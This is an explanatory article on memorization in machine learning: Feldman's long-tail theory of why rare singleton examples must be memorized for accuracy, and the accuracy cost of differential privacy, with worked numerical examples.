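# The trade-off between limiting memorization and preserving accuracy in machine learning

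## What it means for a learner to memorize, and what differential privacy limits

In machine learning, memorization means fitting training examples whose labels a model could not have predicted from the rest of its data. Models memorize a great deal. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that modern image and text classifiers typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training data, but often only 50 to 80% on new data. The same algorithms can fit over 90% of the labels in a large photograph collection even when all the labels have been replaced with random ones, which a model can fit only by memorizing them.

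Memorization is a privacy concern because a model that depends heavily on one person's record can reveal it. The main formal defence is differential privacy, a limit on how much any one record can change the result of training. Models trained under this limit tend to be less accurate. There is also a theoretical argument that on some kinds of data no algorithm can come close to the best possible accuracy without memorizing. The claim that this explains the accuracy lost under differential privacy needs its own evidence.

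### Training data with a long tail

Suppose a program must sort photographs into ten categories, such as "bird". Its training set contains *n* photographs, each labeled with a category. A learning algorithm takes the training set and produces a model, a function from photographs to labels. Training error is the share of training photographs that the model mislabels, and test error is the share it mislabels among new photographs from the same source. The generalization gap is test error minus training error, so a model that mislabels 1% of its training photographs and 25% of new ones has a gap of 24 percentage points.

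Images in the category "bird" can look very different, such as pigeons on a pavement and gulls against the sky. Feldman therefore treats a category as a mixture of subpopulations, which are clusters of similar examples that share a label, such as one bird species seen from one angle. These clusters may not match any group people have a name for, because which images count as similar depends on how the algorithm represents them. A few subpopulations are common, and a great many are rare. The rare ones form the long tail of the data and together make up a substantial share of it. A standard model of such data is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on.

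Any finite sample from a long-tailed distribution will miss some subpopulations and include others exactly once. A training example that is the only one from its subpopulation is called a singleton. Singletons can be common. Feldman calculates that if 50,000 subpopulations follow a Zipf distribution and the training set has 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons. In the bird collection, suppose the singleton is a photograph of a sleeping nightjar, camouflaged against dead leaves. The collection has thousands of pigeons but no other nightjar.

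*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the literature conflates several forms of rarity. A whole category may have few examples. A category with many examples may include some that are valid but atypical, such as the nightjar. Other examples look rare only because they are noise, such as a pigeon labelled "frog".

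### Label memorization

Feldman's definition compares training with an example to training without it. Let *A* be the learning algorithm, *S* the training set, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) the *i*-th photograph and its label, and *h* the model that comes out. Then

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ when *A* trains on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ when *A* trains on *S* without example *i*].

The probabilities are over the algorithm's randomness, such as the random values from which a neural network starts. Suppose that models trained on the full collection label the nightjar photograph "bird" 95% of the time, and that models trained on everything except this photograph do so 10% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten labels. The label memorization of the nightjar is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. For one of the pigeons, the two probabilities might both be 0.99, which gives a score of zero because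 models label the pigeon correctly just as often without training on it. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The score can be negative if training on an example makes the model less likely to predict that example's label, though this should rarely happen with practical algorithms.

Singletons and memorized examples overlap but are not the same. A swan photographed from an odd angle may be the only picture of its kind, yet the model can still label it "bird" using what it learned from other examples, so its memorization score is low. The pigeon labelled "frog" belongs to a subpopulation that has many examples, but a model can reproduce its label only by memorizing it.

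Averaged over the whole training set, label memorization turns out to be the generalization gap in another form. The average of the first probability in the definition is the model's accuracy on its training data, or one minus the training error. In the second probability the model meets a photograph that it has not seen, after training on the other *n* − 1. If all the photographs are independent draws from one source, the left-out photograph is as good as a new one, so the average of the second probability is, in expectation, one minus the test error of a model trained on *n* − 1 examples. Subtracting gives

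average label memorization = test error (after training on *n* − 1 examples) − training error.

The difference between training on *n* − 1 and on *n* examples is typically negligible, so the model with 1% training error and 25% test error has an average score of about 0.24. (The lemma as printed in Feldman's paper subtracts the two errors in the opposite order, which would make the average negative whenever a model does better on its training data than on new data. The order used here follows from the definition.) The average does not determine how the scores are distributed. Roughly a quarter of the labels could have scores near 1, or every label could have a score near 0.24. A small gap also does not imply a good model, since a program that guesses at random has no gap and memorizes nothing.

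### Why memorizing is not the same as overfitting

Overfitting usually means fitting the training data in a way that makes predictions on new data worse. A memorization score cannot show this, because it measures an example's effect on the prediction for that same example. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines a training example's influence on another photograph as the change in the chance of classifying that photograph correctly when the example is added to the training set. Label memorization is an example's influence on itself, and whether it improves predictions on other photographs depends on the example's influence on them.

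The nightjar and the mislabelled pigeon may both score 0.85. If new photographs include other nightjars on dead leaves, a model that has memorized the first one will probably recognize more of them, which lowers test error. A model that has memorized the pigeon's "frog" label may mislabel other pigeons, which raises test error. If no new photographs include a nightjar, memorizing the first one has no effect that a test could detect.

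Real collections contain both kinds. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of training examples had scores of 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images they looked at were a mixture of atypical pictures, outliers and wrongly labelled images, so a high score is not evidence that the model is at fault or that the example is useful. They estimated the scores from models trained on random subsets holding 70% of the data, because retraining at least once for every left-out example would have taken far too much computation. An example has fewer near neighbours in a smaller training set, so the estimates are probably somewhat higher than the leave-one-out scores.

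### Membership, extraction and bits

Label memorization covers only labels. A model may also retain the photograph itself, or a sentence, and researchers have other measures for that.

Membership inference means using a model to decide whether a given example was in its training set. If the model was trained on the records of cancer patients, correctly identifying a member reveals that person's diagnosis. The usual measures of success are the true-positive rate, the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attacker mistakes for members.

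Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text or images from its training data. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common test for language models. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage from the training data, lets it continue with the most likely token at each step, and checks whether the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. Looser versions accept small differences, or compute the probability that the model would produce the passage when it samples its output at random. These tests can give different results. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the most likely continuation from the model Llama 1 13B differed from the book by a single punctuation mark, so the exact test recorded no extraction, although the model had a 14% chance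 of producing the true text.

A third approach measures excess memorization, the information, in bits, that a model holds about its training set beyond what it holds about the distribution the data came from.

These measures can disagree. A pigeon photograph with a label score of zero could still be recoverable from the model in full.

### What differential privacy permits

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomized training algorithm. It concerns neighbouring training sets, meaning two sets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. In the form that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give for machine learning, an algorithm *A* satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if for all neighbours *S* and *S*′, and every set *E* of possible outputs,

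Pr[*A*(*S*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*S*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

The output of training is a model, so *E* could be the set of all models that label the nightjar photograph "bird". The two training sets can swap places in the inequality, so it limits how much a record can raise or lower the probability of *E*. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. If both were 0, the output could not depend on the data, and the model would be useless.

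When δ is zero, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The guarantee also limits membership inference. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) states that an attacker's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With δ at zero, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the training set can therefore reach a confidence of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) also derives this bound. The last column of the table applies the inequality, in both directions, to the nightjar.

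| ε (with δ = 0) | Largest probability ratio | Attacker's confidence, from a start of 50% | Chance of the label "bird", if 0.10 without the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | at most 52.5% | at most 0.11 |
| 1 | 2.72 | at most 73.1% | at most 0.27 |
| 8 | 2,981 | at most 99.97% | at most 0.9997 |

By itself, then, ε = 8 rules out very little. Ponomareva and colleagues still describe values up to 10 as a widely used target that gives reasonable protection for many applications. They call a guarantee "strong" only when ε is 1 or less, and do not consider a guarantee above 10 sufficient evidence of anonymity.

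The second number, δ, allows the limit on the ratio to fail. In the worst case, a record could, with probability δ, cause an output that would never occur without it, which would expose the record with certainty. Over *n* records, the expected number of such exposures is δ*n*, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/*n*. When the common methods that add bell-curve noise exceed the stated ratio, they still satisfy a looser one, so they do not expose a record with certainty.

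A weak-looking ε can be acceptable partly because a single pair (ε, δ) often understates the protection. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, examined a training run with DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm. The run's (ε, δ) pair alone guaranteed only that an attacker with a false-positive rate of 10% would find at most 99.95% of the members, while a full analysis of the same run lowered that limit to 61%. They also show that ε values computed at different δ are not comparable, since a realistic algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

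### The privacy unit

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record, called the privacy unit, so two guarantees with the same ε can protect very different things. The unit may be one photograph or all the photographs from one user. For language models it is often a stretch of text whose length the engineers chose for other reasons, and ε = 8 for 32 tokens is a much weaker guarantee than ε = 8 for 128 tokens. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because a picture that appears five times in the training set counts as five records.

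A guarantee for a small unit implies a much weaker one for a larger unit. Suppose each birdwatcher contributes up to 20 photographs and the algorithm satisfies DP for single photographs with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. By the calculation in Ponomareva and colleagues, the implied guarantee for a birdwatcher has ε = 40 and δ of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is close to no guarantee. Algorithms that protect whole users directly can do better, but they also restrict the model more, because one birdwatcher may have supplied every picture of a subpopulation. Comparing ε across papers also requires checking how each defines neighbouring datasets. Some papers let neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of a record instead of its addition or removal, and at equal ε that guarantee is roughly twice as strong.

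### Predictions that rest on one example

When the unit is a single example, DP limits label memorization directly. Feldman gives the simple bound mem ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ. At ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, no label can have a score above about 0.11. At ε = 1 the simple bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out, but applying the DP inequality in both directions gives a tighter bound of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46. The nightjar's score of 0.85 is therefore impossible at ε = 1. Training on its photograph cuts the chance of a wrong label from 0.90 to 0.05, a factor of 18, which DP permits only when ε is about 2.9 or more. The definition would allow this at ε = 8, but only an experiment can show whether a given private algorithm memorizes the nightjar.

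A private algorithm can learn to label a pigeon on a pavement "bird" because thousands of photographs support that label, and removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The label for the sleeping nightjar rests on a single photograph, and a private algorithm can learn only a little from any one example.

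## Why rare examples can make memorization necessary for accuracy

Whether a learner needs the label of the only nightjar photograph in its training data depends on how often new photographs show nightjars, and a single photograph is weak evidence about that. Feldman builds a theory on this uncertainty and concludes that, on long-tailed data, a learner must memorize the labels of singletons like this photograph to come close to the best achievable accuracy, even though many of those labels will turn out to be useless.

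### The unknown frequency of a singleton

If sleeping nightjars make up one in 50,000 of the photographs a source produces, a collection of *n* = 50,000 photographs from that source has about a 37% chance of containing exactly one and a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains one, learning the label from that photograph raises accuracy on new photographs by up to 1/*n*, or 0.002 percentage points. Across thousands of subpopulations like this one, these gains can add up to several percentage points.

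Another singleton might show a bird through a wet windscreen at night, a kind of picture that makes up one in a billion. Any given subpopulation this rare will almost certainly be absent from the collection, but if there are enough such subpopulations, some will appear. Memorizing the label of the windscreen picture improves accuracy by practically nothing, because so few new pictures will be of that kind.

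Feldman calls subpopulations like the nightjar's "atypical" and those like the windscreen's "outliers". Each has only one photograph in the collection, so a learner with no other data cannot distinguish the two kinds. Memorizing both labels does not reduce the learner's accuracy, provided that the labels are correct, whereas memorizing neither makes it less accurate on nightjars.

### The model

Feldman simplifies the problem to *N* separate points, each standing for a subpopulation, with no notion of similarity between them. Each point independently gets a frequency picked at random from a list π of *N* possible frequencies, and the frequencies are then rescaled to sum to 1. The learner may know the list, but not which point got which frequency.

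The labels come from a random labelling function, chosen independently of how common each point is. The argument matters most when nobody can predict a point's label before seeing it. The learner receives *n* random draws with their labels and outputs a model. The learner's score is the model's expected error on new draws, averaged over all the problems this process can generate.

Feldman compares this score with opt, the lowest expected error any algorithm could achieve with the same information. Opt is usually well above zero because some points never appear in the training set, and even the best algorithm can only guess their labels.

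### The cost of a missed label

Let *Z* be a training set, and let missₖ be the expected number of distinct points that appear exactly *k* times in *Z* and that the trained model mislabels. Feldman's main theorem (Theorem 2.3) states that for every algorithm and every training set,

expected error ≥ opt + τ₁ · miss₁ + τ₂ · miss₂ + … + τₙ · missₙ.

The coefficient for singletons is

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(*n*−1)],

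where α is the frequency of a single point and the averages run over the frequencies that the model can assign to it. In words, τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared once in *n* draws. Mislabelling a point costs as much accuracy as the point is frequent. The learner does not know the frequency, so its expected loss is the expected frequency. For a point seen *k* times, the powers of α rise to *k* + 1 in the numerator and *k* in the denominator, and the power of (1 − α) falls to *n* − *k* in both.

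The proof first splits the error into a sum over points. Frequencies and labels are independent, so evidence in the training set about one gives no information about the other. Each point therefore contributes the chance that the model mislabels it, multiplied by its expected frequency given the training set.

Bayes' rule gives that expected frequency. If a point has frequency α, the probability of drawing a particular sample that contains it *k* times is α^*k* (1 − α)^(*n*−*k*) times the probability of the other draws given that they avoid this point. The second factor does not depend on α, so it cancels. τₖ is then the average of the possible values of α, each weighted by its prior probability times α^*k* (1 − α)^(*n*−*k*).

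Labels in this basic model are always correct, so an algorithm can avoid error on every point it has seen by repeating the label it saw. On unseen points, the best it can do is predict the most likely label given the data. An algorithm that does both achieves opt. Any other algorithm's error exceeds opt by τₖ for each point that it saw *k* times and mislabels, plus any excess error on unseen points, which gives the inequality. The best algorithm doesn't use the list π, so a learner can be optimal without information about how long the tail is.

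### Two frequencies, worked by hand

In one of Feldman's examples, the list contains *n*/2 points of frequency 1/*n* and *n*²/2 points of frequency 1/*n*², so each group makes up half of the data. There are two equally likely labels. A point of frequency α appears exactly once with probability *n*α(1 − α)^(*n*−1), which gives the third and fourth rows of the table for large *n*.

| | Atypical points | Outliers |
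|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each point | 1/*n* | 1/*n*² |
| Number of points | *n*/2 | *n*²/2 |
| Chance that a given point appears exactly once | about 0.37 | about 1/*n* |
| Expected number of singletons | about 0.18*n* | about 0.5*n* |

About 0.68*n* of the training examples are singletons, and about 27% of these are atypical. The outliers are so rare that they add almost nothing to the average frequency, so τ₁ ≈ 0.27 × 1/*n* = 0.27/*n*. An algorithm that mislabels *n*/2 of the singletons has an expected error at least 0.5*n* × 0.27/*n* ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points, above the optimum. The optimal error is about 34%, because 68% of new data points are missing from the training set and a guess between two labels is wrong half the time.

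Suppose instead that the learner knew every point's frequency. It could then skip all the outliers, which would add only about 0.5*n* × 1/*n*² = 0.5/*n* to its error, a negligible amount. It would still have to memorize the useful labels, those of the 0.18*n* atypical singletons. The learner therefore has to memorize the outliers' useless labels, which are 73% of the singletons' labels here, only because it doesn't know the frequencies.

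The example also shows why older theory advised against memorizing. Standard bounds limit how far test error can exceed training error, based for instance on how well a class of models can fit random labels. A bound that ignores the list π must hold even when every singleton is an outlier, in which case memorizing singletons never helps. Feldman points out that someone who used such a bound to decide how many labels to memorize would memorize no singletons.

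### The cost under a Zipf distribution

For a Zipf distribution with *N* = *n* = 50,000, Feldman calculates τ₁ ≈ 0.47/*n*, so a point that appears once in the sample has an expected true frequency of a little under half its sample frequency of 1/*n*. These singletons are about 17% of the training set, so mislabelling all of them would add about 0.17 × 0.47 ≈ 0.08 to the error. Guessing among ten equally likely labels is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the added error to about 7 percentage points. The best achievable error in this setting is about 15%, so an algorithm that does no better than guessing on the singletons would have an error of about 22%. With two labels instead of ten, guessing would add about 4 points to an optimal error of 8.5%.

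These figures illustrate the theory but do not predict the loss on any real dataset. Feldman's evidence that real data have long tails comes partly from datasets with additional human annotations, such as an object-recognition benchmark in which the visibility patterns of buses and people follow a long-tailed distribution. But the subpopulations relevant to a learning algorithm need not match these annotations, and nobody can determine their number and frequencies just by inspecting a set of photographs.

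### When no frequencies lie near 1/*n*

However many singletons there are, memorizing them is worthwhile only if some come from subpopulations with frequencies around 1/*n*. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5*n*) times the share of the data with frequencies between 1/(3*n*) and 2/*n*. This bound is simple but loose. For the Zipf distribution above, it gives about 0.03/*n*, while the exact value is 0.47/*n*.

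A companion result (Lemma 2.7) covers distributions with a gap in frequencies around 1/*n*. Let θ be a frequency of at most 1/(2*n*), and let β be the share of the data made up of points with frequency θ or less. If no point has a frequency between θ and *t*/*n*, where *t* = ln(1/(θβ)) + 2, then τ₁ is at most 2θ.

Suppose *n* is again 50,000, half the data consists of points that each have a frequency of one in five billion, and the other half consists of points that each have a frequency of at least one in 2,000. About half the training examples are then singletons. A point from the common half appears 25 times or more on average, and the chance that it appears only once is well under one in a billion. Every singleton is therefore almost certainly an outlier. An algorithm that memorizes none of them loses at most 1/*n*, or 0.002 percentage points, of accuracy.

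The conclusion depends on both the source of the data and the size of the training set. A subpopulation that makes up one photograph in a million is an outlier in a collection of 50,000 but atypical in a collection of a million. Collecting more data shifts the critical range to lower frequencies.

### From fitting to memorizing

The theorem is about fitting, which means giving a training example its training label. It is not about memorization, and an algorithm can fit some singletons, such as the swan photographed from an odd angle, without memorizing them.

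Rearranging the definition of label memorization links the two:

chance of mislabelling the example after training on it = chance of mislabelling it after training without it − label memorization.

If the other photographs leave the model with a 90% chance of mislabelling the nightjar, bringing this to zero requires a memorization score of 0.90. If they leave a 5% chance, a score of 0.05 is enough. The theorem therefore requires memorization only for singletons whose labels the learner cannot predict from the rest of the data. (The same equation turns a cap on memorization into a minimum loss of accuracy.)

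A label can be unpredictable because the other examples lack the necessary information, or because no practical algorithm finds the pattern even though a simple rule exists. Feldman's argument covers both cases, but a better algorithm might remove the need to memorize only in the second. It is hard to know which case applies to a trained image classifier. Pretraining on other photographs, for example, can make a previously unpredictable label predictable.

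### Wrong labels

Real datasets contain errors, and Feldman extends the theorem to cover them. The extension uses the confidence margin of a singleton's label, which is the probability that the label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative, or zero if that difference is negative. (The printed formula takes the minimum of zero and the difference, but Feldman must mean the maximum, because the minimum could never be positive and would make the bound vacuous.) Failing to fit the singleton now adds the margin times τ₁ to the error.

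Suppose an annotator picks one of ten labels at random for 20% of the photographs and labels the rest correctly. If nothing else is known about a singleton, its label is right with probability 0.82 and each alternative with probability 0.02, so the margin is 0.80. Out of 1,000 such singletons, about 180 have wrong labels. A learner that memorizes all 1,000 gets about 820 of the subpopulations right, while one that guesses gets about 100. The memorizing learner would do better if it could leave out the 180 errors, but it can't identify them from the data.

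A mislabelled pigeon is different, because thousands of other pigeons make "frog" an unlikely label. The margin is zero, so the theorem gives no reason to fit the label. With noisy labels, the best strategy may therefore be to memorize the singletons without fitting the whole training set. The argument also weakens as errors become more common among rare examples. The conditions that Li and colleagues list for Feldman's result include a low noise rate and rare subpopulations that make up a sizeable part of the data, such as 5 to 10%.

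### From isolated points to photographs

In the basic model, the same point can appear in both the training set and new data, but a photograph almost never recurs exactly. Changing any model's predictions on the training photographs alone would ruin its training accuracy but leave its test error the same. Fitting the training photographs can therefore affect test error only if the model's prediction on a training example is tied to its predictions on similar ones.

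Feldman calls this tie subpopulation coupling. Each of the *N* points becomes a cluster of examples that share one label. An algorithm has coupling λ₁ if, for a singleton, the distribution of its predictions on that example is within total variation distance 1 − λ₁ of the distribution of its predictions on a random member of the same cluster. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of labels. If a model is certain to mislabel the nightjar photograph, it must then mislabel at least a fraction λ₁ of all nightjar photographs, and the expected loss in accuracy is at least λ₁ · τ₁. With λ₁ = 0.5, the 7-point loss in the Zipf example falls to about 3.5 points.

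(Feldman states the bound with the factor λ₁ for all cases. When a randomized algorithm mislabels the singleton only with some probability *q*, the definition by itself guarantees an error of *q* − (1 − λ₁) on the cluster, which is less than λ₁ · *q*. The two agree when λ₁ is 1.)

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has full coupling if every example is closer to all members of its own cluster than to any member of another. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate the training data by a wide margin, if the data have enough dimensions for different clusters to point in nearly perpendicular directions. Clusters around randomly placed centres satisfy this when the number of dimensions is roughly *n*² or more. There is no such proof for deep networks, but Feldman argues that they probably show coupling too,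 because their final layers behave somewhat like nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model gives each cluster one label and treats clusters as unrelated, so a memorized label helps only within its own cluster. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) study a linear model in which memorization can help more widely. Each example combines a few features, some common and some rare, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. They analyse the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data as closely as possible. This solution has usable weights even for many features that appear only once, so it can handle new examples that combine several such features that never occurred together in training. If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error on an example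 with *t* of these features is at most about σ²*t*, because each feature adds the noise from its single observation.

Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to add up the values of three images. Most images showed digits, but some showed handwritten characters from classes that each appeared exactly once. Networks that processed each image separately and memorized the training data could predict sums involving two of these characters. Networks did much worse if they processed the three images as one, or if strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept them from memorizing. In such data, memorizing an example can improve accuracy more than the frequency of its own cluster suggests. The experiment shows that memorization helps these networks, a weaker claim than Feldman's that every algorithm needs it.

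How much a learner loses by not memorizing should also depend on how thoroughly the training set covers the source. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with a penalty on memorization. They gave every training image an extra random label and trained a small additional layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images, so they penalized the network whenever the layer succeeded. On the full ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million images, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which is much smaller, it lowered test accuracy while training accuracy stayed the same. When they trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the subset was large. On a long-tailed version of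 ImageNet, the penalized network could no longer recognize the classes with few images.

The losses on small and long-tailed collections agree with Feldman's theory. The gain on full ImageNet is weaker evidence against it than it appears, for two reasons. First, a network can have features that identify an image without having memorized its label. For example, it can tell two pigeons apart and still label both from what it learned about pigeons in general. Second, the penalty mostly moved memorization to other layers. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the last layer, random labels became easier to predict from several earlier layers. When they applied it to all layers, the gain in test accuracy disappeared.

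An older objection uses a similar measure, a network's ability to fit random labels. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that some forms of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, reduce this ability with little effect on accuracy on real labels. They concluded that memorization is not necessary for learning. Feldman replies that nearly all of their regularized networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, with a test accuracy of at most 78%. Because average memorization equals the generalization gap, those networks had memorized a good deal.

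Feldman measures loss against opt, the error of the best algorithm that faces the same uncertainty, averaged over random problems. An error several points above opt may well be acceptable, and a learner then does not need to memorize. The theorem also does not show that any real network is near opt, or that memorizing every singleton would bring a network near it. If a network that limits memorization does badly, other faults in its training may be responsible.

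### Harmless interpolation and necessary interpolation

Theorists have also studied why fitting the training data perfectly, called interpolation, often does so little harm. A perfect fit to noisy labels reproduces the noise, and textbooks used to warn that this would ruin predictions. Cases where it does not are called benign overfitting.

Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, studied a method that predicts a weighted average of nearby training values. A training point's weight grows without limit as the distance to it shrinks, so the prediction passes exactly through every training value. They proved that the method can still learn at the best possible rate under standard smoothness assumptions. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, describe this method's prediction as a smooth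 estimate with a small spike at each training point. For linear regression, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, showed when the smallest-weight solution that fits noisy data perfectly is nearly optimal. One requirement is that the directions in parameter space that are unimportant for prediction greatly outnumber the training examples.

In Feldman's theory, a narrow spike means almost no coupling. The model reproduces the training value at one point, but its predictions even close by are almost the same as if it had not fitted that value. Fitting the noise therefore neither harms nor improves its accuracy elsewhere. Feldman's argument requires coupling, so that fitting the label of one nightjar photograph makes the model more likely to give the same label to the others.

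These results also do not show that interpolation is needed. Feldman and Zhang note that standard methods that do not interpolate achieve the optimal error under the same conditions. However, *Memorize to Generalize* (2022) identifies linear regression problems in which a model's training error must be well below the noise level for it to predict optimally. Interpolation can also reduce accuracy. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) discusses "tempered" overfitting, in which a model that interpolates noisy data stays worse than optimal however much data it gets, but still does better than guessing.

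Part of the gap between the two theories comes from how they describe data. Many analyses of benign overfitting in classifiers represent an example as a signal shared by its class plus random noise that has the same distribution in every class, so memorizing the noise cannot help classify new examples. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) let the noise distribution differ by class. They prove that a small convolutional network can use what it memorized to classify atypical examples if the noise is similar enough within a class, relative to its similarity to the noise in other classes and adjusted for the number of examples in each. If both this similarity and the shared signal are weak, memorizing is harmful and the test error stays above a fixed level.

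In *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) object that much of this work allows only one cluster per class, which leaves out the rare clusters that create a need to memorize. Their model adds a rare cluster, which they motivate with film reviews. Most negative reviews contain negative phrases, but a few are full of praise until the final verdict. In the model, positive reviews form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster around a point μ. A share *p* of the negative reviews lies around −μ and the other 1 − *p* around 3μ, so the positive cluster sits between the two negative ones.

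A linear classifier that represents each class by one cluster draws a single boundary between −μ and μ, so it misclassifies the misleading negative reviews. Its error stays near (1 − *p*)/2, or 5% when *p* = 0.9, however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that fits two clusters to the negative class can bring its error close to zero. Extra capacity does not necessarily do harm. When Bolatov and colleagues fitted 30 clusters to each class in a two-dimensional version, the classifier's boundary was still fairly simple and close to the best one.

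In this model, a classifier needs enough capacity to represent a rare cluster, but that does not by itself require memorizing individual examples. With *p* = 0.9 and 300 reviews, about 15 fall in the rare cluster. Removing one of them changes the fitted classifier very little, so that review's label memorization is low. A single review becomes decisive only when the rare cluster's frequency is around 1/*n*, and ignoring the whole cluster then lowers accuracy by only about 1/*n*. The total loss is large only if there are many such clusters.

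## How much accuracy a limit on memorization costs in theory

An algorithm that is limited in how much it can memorize labels will get some singletons wrong, and each one adds τ₁ to its expected error. Feldman uses this to derive a lower bound on the error added by any limit on memorization, including the limit that differential privacy imposes. The bound is high when the privacy budget is small, but close to zero at ε = 8. Differential privacy also reduces accuracy in ways unrelated to rare examples.

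### A cap on label memorization

Feldman calls an algorithm γ-memorization-limited if no example, in any training set, has a label memorization score above γ. With γ = 0.5, training on the nightjar photograph could raise the chance that the model labels it "bird" from 0.10 to at most 0.60.

Take a singleton, and let *p* be the probability of its most likely label given the rest of the data. A model trained without the singleton mislabels it with probability at least 1 − *p*, on average over the labels it might have. Training on the singleton lowers that probability by at most γ, so at least 1 − *p* − γ remains. Multiplying by τ₁ and adding up the singletons gives Feldman's Corollary 4.6:

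expected error ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[sum over singletons of margin × (1 − *p* − γ)].

The margin is the singleton label's confidence margin, which is 1 when labels are always correct. With ten equally likely labels, *p* is 0.1, so a model with memorization capped at 0.5 must mislabel at least 40% of the singletons. In the Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, mislabelling all the singletons would add 8 points to the error, so the cap adds at least 3.2 points. If annotators label 20% of the examples at random, the margin is 0.8 and the minimum increase in error falls to about 2.6 points.

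The inequality also holds with the singletons' average score in place of γ, which shows how much memorization good accuracy requires. To come within one point of the best error in this example, an algorithm needs an average score of at least 0.78 on the singletons.

Feldman's own numerical case has only 5,000 subpopulations, again with Zipf frequencies, ten labels and 50,000 examples. The best achievable error is about 1.8%, and a memorization cap of 0.5 nearly doubles it by adding about 1.5 percentage points. Singletons are only about 2% of the training set. But even the rarest subpopulation has a frequency of about 1.1/*n*, so none are outliers, and τ₁ is about 1.79/*n*. The added error is therefore 0.0204 × 1.79 × 0.4 ≈ 0.015.

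### A privacy budget as a cap

A private algorithm's memorization score for an example is at most (e^ε − 1)*q* + δ, where *q* is the chance that the model predicts the example's training label when trained without that example. Since *q* is at most 1, the score cannot exceed e^ε − 1 + δ, so the algorithm is memorization-limited with γ equal to that value.

(Feldman also states this cap for algorithms that protect only the labels, but there it fails. A program that predicts "bird" for every photograph in its training set and "frog" for all others never looks at the labels, so it protects them perfectly. Yet a bird photograph has a memorization score of 1.)

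Replacing *q* by 1 throws away most of the information, because *q* is small for exactly the examples that a model needs to memorize. Feldman's Theorem 4.8 avoids this. Suppose a singleton's label is equally likely to be any of |Y| labels. Without access to that label, a model is right with probability 1/|Y| on average, whatever it predicts. Access to the label can multiply the probability of each prediction by at most e^ε and add at most δ, so

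chance of labelling the singleton correctly ≤ e^ε/|Y| + δ.

If the labels are not equally likely, *p* replaces 1/|Y|. The theorem requires only a weak form of privacy that protects the label alone and covers the model's prediction on just one photograph at a time. With ten labels, ε = 1 and negligible δ, a private model gets a singleton right at most 27% of the time. At ε = ln 6 (about 1.8), the maximum is 60%. The error is then at least 40%, the same as with a memorization cap of 0.5, so Feldman treats the two restrictions as equally harmful to accuracy.

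For algorithms that protect labels, this understates the accuracy lost to privacy. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact limit for δ = 0. Suppose the model outputs the true label with probability *c*, whichever label is the true one. Privacy then requires it to output each of the nine wrong labels with probability at least *c*/e^ε, because any of them could have been the true one. The ten probabilities sum to 1, so *c* + 9*c*/e^ε ≤ 1, and *c* is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 9). At ε = ln 6 that is 40% instead of 60%, and the loss in Feldman's numerical case rises from 1.5 to 2.2 points. Randomized response, an old survey technique, achieves this limit by keeping the true label with probability *c* and otherwise substituting one of the others at random.

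### Subpopulations with a few examples

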